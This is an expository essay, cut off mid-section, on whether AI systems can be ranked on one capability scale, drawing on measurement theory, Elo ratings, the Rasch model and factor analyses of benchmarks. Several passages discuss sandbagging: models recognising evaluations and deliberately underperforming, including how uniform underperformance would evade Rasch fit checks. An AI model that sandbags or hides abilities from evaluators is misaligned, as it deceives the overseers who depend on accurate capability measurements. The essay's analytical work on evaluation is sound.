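# Whether AI capability can be ordered on a single scale under adversarial evaluation

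## What would it mean to put AI systems on a single scale?

Capability evaluations test what AI systems can do. Developers use the results to decide whether a system is fit for release, and customers use them to choose between products. The results are usually published as a ranking, with one number for each system, and readers conclude that one system is more capable than another. Such a ranking makes sense only if AI systems can be ordered on a single scale, as people can be ordered by height. The order of people's heights is the same whoever measures them, and being measured doesn't change anyone's height. AI systems may differ in both respects. Some can recognise that they are being tested, and evaluators may design a test around what they expect a particular system to do. Whether a single scale of capability is possible under those conditions is partly a question of theory and partly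 a question for experiments with language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

### Capability, score and the parties to a test

The agent is the system under test, together with the tools and prompts it runs with. The definition includes tools because developers wrap their models in extra software, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls scaffolding. The report gives the example of an external calculator that improves a model's performance in mathematics. The same model with and without a calculator therefore counts as two agents, which may well rank differently. The evaluator is whoever designs and runs the test and draws conclusions from it. The grader turns the agent's behaviour into a verdict or a score, and can be a person, a program that compares answers with a key, or another AI model.

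A capability is what an agent can do when it tries, and its score on a particular occasion often fails to reflect that for mundane reasons. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on using test results to choose training data, lists some of them. A model may fail an item because of accidental instability in the text it generates, because of ambiguous wording, or because the grading program misread its answer. To address this, the paper groups test items that share similar conditions and defines capability as the model's consistent pattern of behaviour across one or more such groups.

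Grouping of this kind averages out accidental failures but not consistent ones. Bengio and colleagues use "sandbagging" to mean performing below one's capabilities on evaluations, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. Suppose an agent fails every chemistry question because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. This agent lacks the capability if capability is a consistent pattern of behaviour, but has it if capability is what an agent can do when it tries. An evaluator who worries about what a system might do after release needs the second definition, which is harder to apply because nobody observes trying directly.

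An evaluation is adversarial when the agent, the evaluator or both choose their behaviour in light of what the other will do. Neither has to be hostile. An examiner who picks each question after hearing the last answer is running an adversarial evaluation. A written exam with a fixed answer key becomes adversarial once an agent recognises it as an exam and answers differently as a result. *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications* (Fattahi, 2026), a briefing on the report by Bengio and colleagues, lists among its critical findings that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real-world deployment.

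### Four agents and three tests

Suppose four agents take three tests, each of which an agent either passes or fails. Agent D passes only test 1, A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes tests 1 and 3, and C passes all three. We can call one agent at least as good as another if it passes every test that the other passes. C then ranks above all the other agents, and D ranks below them. A and B are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other, because each passes a test that the other fails (test 2 for A and test 3 for B).

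The relation is transitive, so if one agent is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. For example, C passes everything A passes, and A passes everything D passes, so C passes everything D passes. A transitive ranking that may leave some pairs incomparable is a partial order. A weak order also requires any two agents to be comparable, although they may tie. A single scale needs a weak order because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

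A and B are incomparable, not tied, because the tests neither rank one above the other nor show that they match. Treating them as tied causes no contradiction among these four agents, but it does if we add a fifth agent, E, that passes only test 2. A ranks above E, since A passes test 2 and also test 1. B is incomparable with both A and E. If incomparable agents were equal, A and E would both equal B and therefore each other, which contradicts A ranking above E.

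Leaderboards usually get rid of incomparable pairs by averaging. The evaluator gives each test a weight and adds up the weights of the tests an agent passes. Here are the scores, out of 100, under three choices of weights:

| Agent | Tests passed | Equal weights | Weights 50, 30, 20 | Weights 50, 20, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 1, 2 | 67 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 1, 3 | 67 | 70 | 80 |
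| D | 1 | 33 | 50 | 50 |

C ranks first and D last under any positive weights, but A ranks above B exactly when test 2 has more weight than test 3. If test 2 is translation and test 3 is programming, the order of A and B on the leaderboard reflects how much the evaluator cares about each skill. Equal weights hide the most, because A and B then look interchangeable. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) proposes a statistical method for inferring separate abilities from patterns of task performance, and uses a fitted model to make the same point, that systems with similar overall performance can have very different capability levels.

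This matters more when pairs like A and B are common. If nearly every agent that passes test 3 also passes test 2, the choice of weights will rarely change the order, and a single average will do little harm. We need test data to know whether real AI systems follow this pattern.

### From contests to ratings

Some rankings start from head-to-head results rather than separate tests. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes settings in which agents work on tasks alone and their scores are compared from settings in which agents compete directly, as in chess. It places Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where language models answer the same question and people vote for the better answer, in the second group. The raw results are wins and losses between pairs, which then have to be converted into one number per agent.

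The standard tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Each agent $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

The Elo system, originally a way of rating chess players, is the same model on a different scale. It replaces the strength with a rating $r_i$, where $p_i = 10^{r_i/400}$, which gives

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

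If one agent is rated 1200 and another 1000, the 200-point gap implies odds of $10^{0.5}$ to 1, or about 3.16 to 1, so the higher-rated agent should win about 76% of the time. Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction. An evaluator can estimate the ratings by collecting results and choosing the values that would have made those results most probable.

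Ratings of this kind imply predictions that could turn out false. Suppose agent X beats Y 76% of the time and Y beats Z 76% of the time. X is then rated 200 points above Y and 400 above Z, and the formula predicts that X will beat Z 91% of the time, even if they have never played. If X then wins about nine in ten games against Z, the result matches the prediction. But suppose Z beats X 76% of the time. No set of ratings can fit this cycle, because X would have to be rated above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. If each pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings are equal, so the formula predicts an even contest for every pair even though one agent in each pair wins 76% of the time.

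Ratings can mislead even where there is no cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, five votes each rank three agents, X, Y and Z. Z ranks above X in three votes and above Y in three, so it beats each of them head-to-head, which makes it what voting theory calls the Condorcet winner. But X ranks above Y in four votes, which makes up for its narrow loss to Z. X and Z each win six of their ten comparisons, so ratings fitted to these results are equal for both. Lanctot and colleagues show that Elo can even rate another agent above the Condorcet winner.

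### The question, stated precisely

The dispute is over whether one number per agent predicts which agent will do better in comparisons that weren't used to calculate the number, and whether the resulting order stays the same when the grader or opponent changes. Assigning numbers is easy, since any finite set of agents can be numbered, for example alphabetically, and measurement theory has theorems on when such numbers represent a real ordering.

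A little notation makes this exact. Let $S(i, g)$ be the average result that agent $i$ gets when it faces $g$, where $g$ may be a grader, an evaluator's whole procedure or an opponent. Let $G$ be the collection of all the $g$ that matter for some purpose. A single scale exists over $G$ if there is a number $s(i)$ for each agent such that, for every pair of agents $i$ and $j$ and every $g$ in $G$,

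$$s(i) > s(j) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad S(i, g) > S(j, g).$$

If $G$ has only one member, the condition is trivial because $S(i, g)$ is already a number and can serve as $s(i)$, just as any single exam ranks the people who take it. So the claim that AI systems form a single order means very little until someone says what $G$ contains. The claim gets stronger as $G$ gets wider, but it can become too strong to be interesting. A grader who rewards wrong answers would reverse any ranking, and nobody takes that as evidence against a scale of capability. $G$ therefore has to contain only sensible graders and opponents, and people who disagree about single scales often disagree about which ones are sensible.

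The condition is also strict because it must hold for every pair. A score that orders 95% of pairs correctly would satisfy most leaderboard users, and nearly equal agents will swap places by chance if the test is short.

### How a test-taker that reacts could break the scale

A single scale can fail because some agents are incomparable, so that their order changes from one grader to another, or because direct comparisons form a cycle. Both failures can occur even when agents don't react to their tests, as with the four agents above, which only passed or failed. Agents that do react can cause both failures in additional ways.

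Two agents can be incomparable if agent A adapts its answers well to human graders and poorly to automatic checks, while B does the reverse. The two graders then correspond to tests 2 and 3 in the table. With a fixed exam, an evaluator can list the tests in advance and argue about their weights. But an agent that adjusts to its grader may perform differently for every grader it can recognise, so the list is open-ended. If the evaluator also tailors the questions to each agent, the two agents' scores come from different tests, but the condition above compares agents only under the same $g$.

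Sandbagging can make comparable systems look incomparable. If C can pass all three tests but fails test 3 on purpose, its record shows passes on tests 1 and 2, the same as A's. C then appears tied with A and incomparable with B, although it can do everything B can. The order of capabilities hasn't changed, but inferring it from the scores gives the wrong result. An evaluator who has only the passes and failures cannot distinguish this case from genuine incomparability.

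Cycles become possible when agents test each other. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In this version, agent B talks to an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or agent A under instructions to imitate B. B makes up the test as the conversation goes along. A counts as at least as good as B if B identifies the partner correctly with probability at most $1/2 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

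Mitropolsky and colleagues find two gaps in the argument that this relation is transitive, which says that if A can imitate everything B does, and B can imitate C, then A can imitate C too. First, A has shown only that it can do what B asks of it, and B may never have asked for an imitation of C. Second, A's imitation was good enough to fool B, but in the comparison with C the examiner is C, which may ask different questions. An example from the same paper shows how much the result can depend on the examiner. Suppose B asks its partner for a password that every copy of B has in its configuration. A fails every time, however able it is. If A can talk to a copy of B beforehand, it can ask for the password and then pass perfectly, even though its general abilities haven't changed.

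Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the relation is transitive under extra conditions, which become much simpler if one fixed agent acts as examiner in every comparison. The resulting order is relative to that examiner, which is the case where $G$ has a single member. For groups of agents where transitivity fails, they use Elo-like scores that give an agent's expected performance within that group. Although the theory allows cycles, they need not be common in practice. When the researchers ran the game among nine language models, the scores sorted the models into layers broadly consistent with standard benchmarks.

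## What does measurement theory require of a scale?

On the representational view of measurement, numbers measure something when relations among them mirror observed relations among things. Luce and Suppes's *Representational Measurement Theory* gives the example of mass. When two objects are placed on a balance, the heavier one sinks, and we can number all objects so that the one with the larger number always sinks. A cycle, in which A outweighs B, B outweighs C, and C outweighs A, would make this impossible, just as it does for ratings.

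Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. He accepted any consistent rule, so numbering AI systems alphabetically would qualify. Luce and Suppes also require the rule to have an empirical basis, meaning observations that could have come out differently. Every leaderboard is a measurement by Stevens's definition, but whether it meets the stricter one depends on the structure of the results behind it.

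The stricter view raises two mathematical questions: whether any numbers can represent a given set of observations and, if so, how much freedom remains in choosing them.

### From an order to numbers

For a finite set of agents, the existence problem has a complete solution. Write $a \succsim b$ for "$a$ is at least as good as $b$". Numbers $s(a)$ such that

$$a \succsim b \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s(a) \ge s(b)$$

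exist if and only if $\succsim$ is a weak order. The condition is necessary because the order of the real numbers is itself transitive and leaves no pair incomparable. To see that it is sufficient, let $s(a)$ be the number of agents, including $a$ itself, that $a$ is at least as good as. If $a \succsim b$, then by transitivity $a$ is at least as good as everything that $b$ is at least as good as, so $s(a) \ge s(b)$. If $a$ is not at least as good as $b$, comparability means that $b$ is better than $a$. Then $s(b) > s(a)$, because $b$'s count covers everything in $a$'s count and also includes $b$.

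An evaluator can compute the same count when $\succsim$ isn't a weak order, but the result is misleading. For the four agents that pass different sets of the three tests, C gets 4, A and B get 2 each, and D gets 1. A and B look tied, although they are incomparable. Adding agent E, which passes only test 2, raises A's count to 3 and leaves B's at 2, so A now ranks above B even though neither agent has changed.

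Infinite sets need an extra condition, which the economist Gérard Debreu studied in 1954. There must be a countable collection of reference items (one that could be written as a numbered list, possibly endless) such that, whenever one item is better than another, some reference item lies between them or is level with one of them. Suppose agents differ in safety and speed, and each can take any real value. Speed matters only when two agents are equally safe. This is a weak order, but no assignment of real numbers can represent it. Each level of safety would need a separate interval on the number line for its slow and fast agents, and each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

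Software always meets the condition. A program is a finite string of symbols, so the set of all possible programs is countable and can serve as its own reference collection. If AI agents cannot be ordered on a single scale, transitivity or comparability must fail.

### What the numbers allow one to say

Stevens classified scales by how much their numbers can change without losing any information.

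| Scale | Permitted change | Example | What one can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | These two are different |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | This one is higher |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | This gap is twice that gap |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | This one is twice that one |

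Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so an agent rated 1200 is not twice as good as one rated 600. The strengths $p_i$ in the Bradley–Terry formula do have meaningful ratios, because an agent with three times its opponent's strength has three-to-one odds of winning. Both statements assume that the formula fits the results.

Percentages of correct answers are harder to classify. The count of correct answers is exact, but as a measure of capability it is ordinal at best. Suppose one agent passes eight items out of ten and another passes four. If the evaluator adds ten items that both agents pass, the scores change from 80% and 40% to 90% and 70%. The order is the same, but the gap has halved and the first score is no longer double the second.

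*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out Stevens's principle that researchers should use only statistics that don't depend on which legitimate set of numbers they chose. When grades only rank answers, comparisons of averages can depend on that choice. Suppose a grader codes poor, fair, good and excellent answers as 1, 2, 3 and 4. An agent that gives a poor, a fair and an excellent answer averages 2.33, and one that gives three fair answers averages 2. The codes 1, 5, 6 and 7 keep the grades in the same order, but the averages become 4.33 and 5, which puts the second agent ahead. The median answer is fair for both agents under either coding.

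Stevens didn't want to ban averaging ordinal scores. He thought most scales in psychology were ordinal, including those for intelligence, and that averaging had often produced useful results anyway. Some statisticians reject his classification of scales as a guide to practice. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use it to design statistical software ignore the early criticisms of Stevens and later developments in data analysis.

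A scale type also describes a measurement procedure, and a different procedure may measure the same attribute on a stronger type of scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* give hardness as an example. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, but other methods represent hardness on ratio scales. An evaluator whose test only ranks agents therefore hasn't shown that capability itself is only ordinal.

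### Small differences and false ties

A weak order requires ties to be transitive, but measurements from real instruments often violate this. Suppose three agents have true levels of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and a test can detect only differences larger than 0.05. The first and second agents look tied, and so do the second and third, but the test shows that the third is better than the first. The observed relation isn't a weak order, even though the agents' true levels lie on a single scale.

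Duncan Luce introduced the term semiorder in 1956 for relations of this kind, in which one thing ranks above another only if its level is higher by more than a fixed margin. If the levels are pass rates near one half, a margin of 0.05 corresponds to about 770 independent test items per agent at the 95% confidence level. About 1,200 items would reduce the margin to 0.04, and more would start to separate the neighbouring agents.

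The four agents with three tests also form a semiorder, as do all five when E is included. Levels of 3 for C, 1.8 for A, 1.2 for B, 0.5 for E and 0 for D, with a margin of 1, reproduce exactly which pairs are comparable. So we can't tell from the pattern of comparisons alone whether A and B have different strengths or are simply too close to separate, but we can with more data. If they are merely close, a longer test will eventually rank one above the other or confirm that any difference is negligible. If their strengths differ, A will keep winning on test 2 and B on test 3.

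Some patterns do rule out a single scale with a fixed margin. Suppose M2 is better than M1 at mathematics, L2 is better than L1 at languages, and neither M1 nor M2 is comparable with L1 or L2. On a single scale, M2 − M1 and L2 − L1 would each exceed the margin. Their sum equals the sum of M2 − L1 and L2 − M1, so at least one of these two gaps would also exceed the margin. That pair would then be comparable, which contradicts the assumption.

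### Guttman scales and order dimension

In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman described pass-or-fail results that fit a single order perfectly. The tests can be arranged from easy to hard so that every agent that passes a test also passes all the easier ones. An agent's total then determines which tests it passed. Agents D, A and C, with totals of 1, 2 and 3, form a Guttman scale. Among them, a total of 2 means passing tests 1 and 2. Agent B breaks the pattern because it passes tests 1 and 3 but not test 2.

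Perfect Guttman scales are rare, so Guttman proposed a coefficient of reproducibility, equal to one minus the share of entries in the table that are errors. The table for four agents and three tests has twelve entries, and changing one of B's entries would restore the pattern, so the coefficient is $1 - 1/12$, or about 0.92. This sounds high for a table in which two of the four agents can't be ranked against each other. The coefficient can also be high simply because nearly everyone passes the same tests, so researchers check it against a second coefficient that accounts for this.

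The order dimension of a partial order is the least number of complete rankings that together reproduce it, where one agent counts as better than another exactly when every ranking places it higher. For the four agents, two rankings are enough: C, A, B, D and C, B, A, D. Both place C first and D last, but they order A and B differently, so A and B are incomparable. A single ranking would have to place one of them above the other, so the dimension is two.

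The four agents thus need two numbers each, even though they took three tests. If agents showed all eight possible combinations of passes and failures, each would need three. The dimension doesn't measure how common incomparable pairs are. One such pair among a thousand agents raises it from one to two, and it may still be two when half the pairs are incomparable. Cycles are a separate problem, since no number of rankings can reproduce results that aren't transitive.

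### How many trials does a cycle need?

Head-to-head results are usually win rates, so the theory needs a version of transitivity for probabilities. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$, and leave draws aside. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

$$\text{if } p_{ij} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{jk} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } p_{ik} \ge \tfrac12.$$

When $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least 1/2, weak stochastic transitivity requires that $p_{ik}$ also be at least 1/2, and strong stochastic transitivity requires that it be at least as large as both $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$. The relation "wins at least half the time" is a weak order exactly when the weak condition holds. The Elo model implies the strong condition and imposes further constraints.

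In the earlier example, agent X beats Y 76% of the time and Y beats Z 76% of the time, so Elo predicts that X will beat Z 91% of the time. If X beats Z 80% of the time, the strong condition holds but Elo's prediction is too high. If X wins 60% of the time, only the weak condition holds, so the agents can still be ordered, but no set of ratings will predict the win rates well. If X wins 24% of the time, the three agents form a cycle.

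Chance alone often produces cycles. Suppose three equally good agents play an odd number of games per pair, so that every pair has a winner. Two of the eight equally likely combinations of winners are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is one in four, and playing more games doesn't reduce it. Ten equally good agents form 120 groups of three, and on average 30 of these will show a cycle.

To establish that a cycle is real, an evaluator has to show that all three win rates are above one half. The table below gives the number of independent games needed per pair, estimated with the normal approximation. It assumes that the evaluator picked the three agents in advance, wants an 80% chance of detecting a real cycle, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a false one.

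| True win rate in each pair | Games needed per pair |
|---|---|
| 76% | 40 |
| 60% | 290 |
| 55% | 1,170 |
| 52% | 7,300 |

Searching for cycles among ten agents takes more games, because there are 240 possible three-agent cycles (each group of three can cycle in two directions). A standard correction for testing that many cycles raises the requirement at 60% from about 290 games to about 620. The games also have to be independent. Ten games on the same question provide less evidence than one game on each of ten questions.

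### From order to distance

A weak order shows which of two agents is better but not by how much. Physicists measure the size of differences by combining objects, for example by laying rods end to end, but evaluators can't combine agents this way. The physicist Norman Campbell argued on such grounds that psychologists had no real measurement. Debreu in 1960 and, independently, Luce and John Tukey in 1964 replied with additive conjoint measurement, a theory of how two factors together determine a third quantity. In testing, the two factors are the agent's ability and the test's ease, which together determine the pass rate.

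The theory first requires that agents have the same order on every test and that tests have the same order for every agent. Both requirements hold in this invented table of pass rates.

| Agent | Hard test | Medium test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 35% | 45% |
| Q | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| R | 60% | 70% | 90% |

A further condition, double cancellation, fails. P does better on the medium test (35%) than Q does on the hard one (30%), so moving from the hard test to the medium one outweighs the difference in ability between P and Q. Q does better on the easy test (75%) than R does on the medium one (70%), so moving from medium to easy outweighs the difference between Q and R. Both moves together should outweigh the difference between P and R, so P should do better on the easy test than R does on the hard one. However, P passes 45% and R passes 60%.

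The table still ranks the agents in the order R, Q, P on every test. But we cannot assign each agent a number for ability and each test a number for ease so that a higher sum always means a higher pass rate. The conflict would disappear if P passed the easy test 65% of the time. Luce and Suppes use a closely related condition, stated in terms of ties. They explain that such numbers are guaranteed to exist if this condition holds, agents and tests are consistently ordered, and some technical assumptions are met. Abilities and eases then form interval scales with a common unit, so statements about the size of differences in ability make sense.

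A table of three agents and three tests allows only one substantive check of double cancellation once the ordering requirements hold, but a five-by-five table allows 100. Evaluators who test many models on many benchmarks can therefore check it many times.

### The Rasch model

Conjoint measurement starts from the order of the pass rates. Item response theory, the standard statistical approach in educational testing, starts from a formula for them. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, present it as the basis of many recent methods for evaluating AI. With a single ability, the probability that agent $j$ answers item $i$ correctly is

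$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a_i\theta_j - b_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the agent's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger agents from weaker ones.

The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, is the special case in which every $a_i$ equals 1. An agent with ability 2 answers an item of difficulty 1 correctly 73% of the time, and an agent with ability 1 does so 50% of the time. On an item of difficulty 3, the figures are 27% and 12%. The stronger agent's odds of success are 2.72 times the weaker agent's on both items, and would be on any other item, so we can compare two agents regardless of which items they took. The formula is the same as Bradley and Terry's, with the item as the opponent.

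Pass probabilities that follow the Rasch model always satisfy double cancellation. If the discriminations $a_i$ are unequal but all positive, agents keep the same order on every item, but items no longer have the same order of difficulty for every agent. Suppose two items both have $b_i = 0$, and their discriminations are 2 and 0.5. An agent with ability 1 passes the first 88% of the time and the second 62% of the time, so the second is harder for it. An agent with ability −1 passes them 12% and 38% of the time, so the first is harder for it. If ability has several dimensions, agents may also be incomparable.

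### Do tests check their assumptions?

Luce and Suppes leave ability testing out of their survey almost entirely. They write that test designers count correct answers and convert the counts to a standard distribution, but have never stated axioms that the answers must satisfy. The psychologist Joel Michell objects more generally that psychologists have mostly assumed that an ability comes in amounts, with differences of definite sizes, when this is a hypothesis that could be false. They could have tested it with conditions such as double cancellation but rarely did.

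Defenders of testing point out that the conditions are exact and test data are noisy, so even a real quantity would fail some checks by chance. This objection was reasonable until statisticians, notably George Karabatsos from 2001, developed ways to test such conditions on noisy data. Others reply that the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement, so a good fit already provides the check. But the model infers distances from agents' inconsistency. Agents that passed every item below their level and failed every item above it would produce a Guttman pattern, which contains only an order. The data therefore show less about how far apart agents are as the agents become more consistent.

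The few checks researchers have made give mixed results. In 1979, Perline, Wright and Wainer found many violations of the conditions in a parole questionnaire but not in intelligence tests taken by Danish troops. In 2011, Kyngdon found that the conditions held for a reading test only if he rearranged the data in a way that contradicted the items' supposed difficulties. Some tests seem to measure something with the right structure and others seem not to, so AI benchmarks would need checking one at a time.

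The theory behind the objection is disputed. Michell (2020) argues against the whole representational view on realist grounds, holding that numbers are part of the world and that measurement discovers them. Rizza (2025) thinks several recent philosophical assessments have detached measurement theory from the scientific work that gave rise to it, which makes its purpose harder to see.

Jo and Wilson ask AI evaluators to state their theory of capability, meaning how they think an ability produces the answers a benchmark records. This is a more modest requirement than testing axioms. The usual practice of averaging correct answers already assumes that all questions are equally informative. Item response theory instead accounts for question difficulty, and other theories are used to infer mastery of separate skills.

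An analysis of seven small open models' results on eight tasks under four measurement theories illustrates why the choice of theory matters. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, which is some evidence that a ranking can stay the same when the theory changes. The distances between scores were less stable. One model was equally accurate on two tasks but got a lower ability score on the task with easier questions. Two theories that infer separate skills also led to different explanations of poor results on social reasoning. Under one, the models lacked that skill, while under the other, some of the poor results could be due to a lack of world knowledge.

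Jo and Wilson therefore propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators record what a higher score means, what skills the tasks require, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether other theories give the same result. One objection they discuss is that developers need quick, simple benchmarks, and that what a score means doesn't matter if the score tracks progress. They accept such benchmarks for that purpose, but think the assumptions should be explicit once people use the scores for other claims. Another objection is that a benchmark should predict success or failure in actual use, whether or not anyone can interpret its scores. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction is the final test, and answer that an explicit theory makes it clearer what a benchmark predicts.

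### Which assumption does a reactive test break?

Jo and Wilson discuss theories that treat errors as random noise, and argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption. A model's answers shift with the phrasing of a question, the settings that control how the model generates text, and the surrounding context. Some of these shifts are manageable. A shift that affects every agent equally doesn't change their order, and an evaluator can average over many phrasings of a question, as Jo and Wilson did.

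Reactive tests cause a different problem, because the difficulty of an item depends on which agent is taking it. In the Rasch model, this means replacing $b_i$ with $b_{ij}$, a separate difficulty for each combination of item and agent. Only the difference $\theta_j - b_{ij}$ affects the results, so adding 1 to an agent's ability and to the difficulty of all its items changes nothing an evaluator can observe. An agent of ability 2 facing items of difficulty 2 passes half of them, and so does an agent of ability 1 facing items of difficulty 1. An evaluator who assumes the items were equally hard will conclude that the two agents are equally able.

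Choosing questions based on earlier answers does not by itself cause this. Adaptive school exams give stronger candidates harder questions, but they draw them from a bank, and the designers have already estimated each question's difficulty from other people's answers. Each difficulty $b_i$ is the same for everyone, and the scoring allows for it. An examiner who invents questions to exploit one agent's weaknesses has no such estimates. Giving other agents the same questions afterwards helps only if the questions are about as hard for them, and questions aimed at one agent's weaknesses usually aren't.

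Test-takers can also change what a test measures without acting strategically. Luce and Suppes describe experiments in which people identified which of several signals they had just received. In the standard statistical model of this task, the spread of a person's impressions of the same signal was about three times as large with seven possible signals as with two. The result depended on what else the experimenter might have presented.

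An agent that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms makes items harder for itself alone. If it does this only on chemistry questions, its record will fit the Rasch model badly, and person-fit statistics, which flag unusual records, may detect it. But if it lowers its log-odds of success by the same amount $d$ on every item, its probability of success on item $i$ becomes $\sigma(\theta_j - d - b_i)$, the same as for an honest agent with ability $\theta_j - d$. The model then fits as well as it would for that honest agent, but the estimated ability is too low by $d$.

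## How well does one scale fit AI systems on ordinary tests?

When agents simply answer the questions, the evidence favours a single scale of capability, though less strongly than the headline figures suggest. Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. We need this baseline before asking how strategic behaviour affects the scale.

### Why scores rise together

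In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, a positive manifold. Language models' benchmark scores show the same pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) computed the correlation between each pair of eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. All 28 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 with an average of 0.82.

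Spearman's explanation was a single general factor. Let $z_{ij}$ be agent $i$'s score on test $j$, rescaled so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij},$$

where $g_i$ is the agent's level on the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading (how strongly it reflects the factor), and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that agent on that test, including luck. If these leftovers are unrelated across tests, tests $j$ and $k$ correlate at $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

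Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. Here 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of the first loading, so the factor accounts for 81% of the variance on the first test. Three tests are a weak check on the theory, because some set of loadings will usually reproduce any three positive correlations. A fourth test adds three correlations but only one loading, so a single factor can fail to fit the data.

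*AI Cartography* (2026) describes the opposite hypothesis, that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, and calls it the naive assumption of many leaderboards. Under this hypothesis, scores on different benchmarks would be uncorrelated, so the positive correlations among them (the positive manifold) rule it out.

A related technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance across agents, called the first component. With a large sample, this component would capture about 8% of the variance in twelve uncorrelated tests and all of it in twelve perfectly correlated ones. Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components are more than noise, keeping only those that capture more variance than the corresponding components of random data of the same size.

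### What factor analyses of language models find

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 when they analysed 29 models on HELM, a broad set of language tests. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, while Ruan and colleagues described performance with several principal components.

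More recent analyses mostly find one dominant factor. They include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published another, Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

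| Analysis | Sample | Variance explained by the largest factor | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, HELM | 33% of the variance the tests share | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% | 2, one of them general |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half | 1, with a borderline second |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
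| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD dataset | Almost 70% | Up to 3 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 1 |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Recent frontier models, 12 benchmarks | 79% | 1 |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different techniques and tests. Even when one factor fits well, it can leave some links between tests unexplained. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), one factor fitted a set of leaderboard benchmarks once the analysis allowed for a few of these links. For example, a general knowledge test and a school arithmetic test shared some variance beyond the general factor, probably because the knowledge test includes science and mathematics questions.

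Part of the first factor reflects the passage of time. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show high correlations. When Krakauer removed the average improvement with release date from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the factor therefore remains, and models that are better than average for their release date on one benchmark tend to be better on the others too.

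Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

A second piece of evidence for specialisation is also weaker than it looks. After Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But all five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's remaining scores had to add up to roughly zero, which alone forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, such as advanced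 mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

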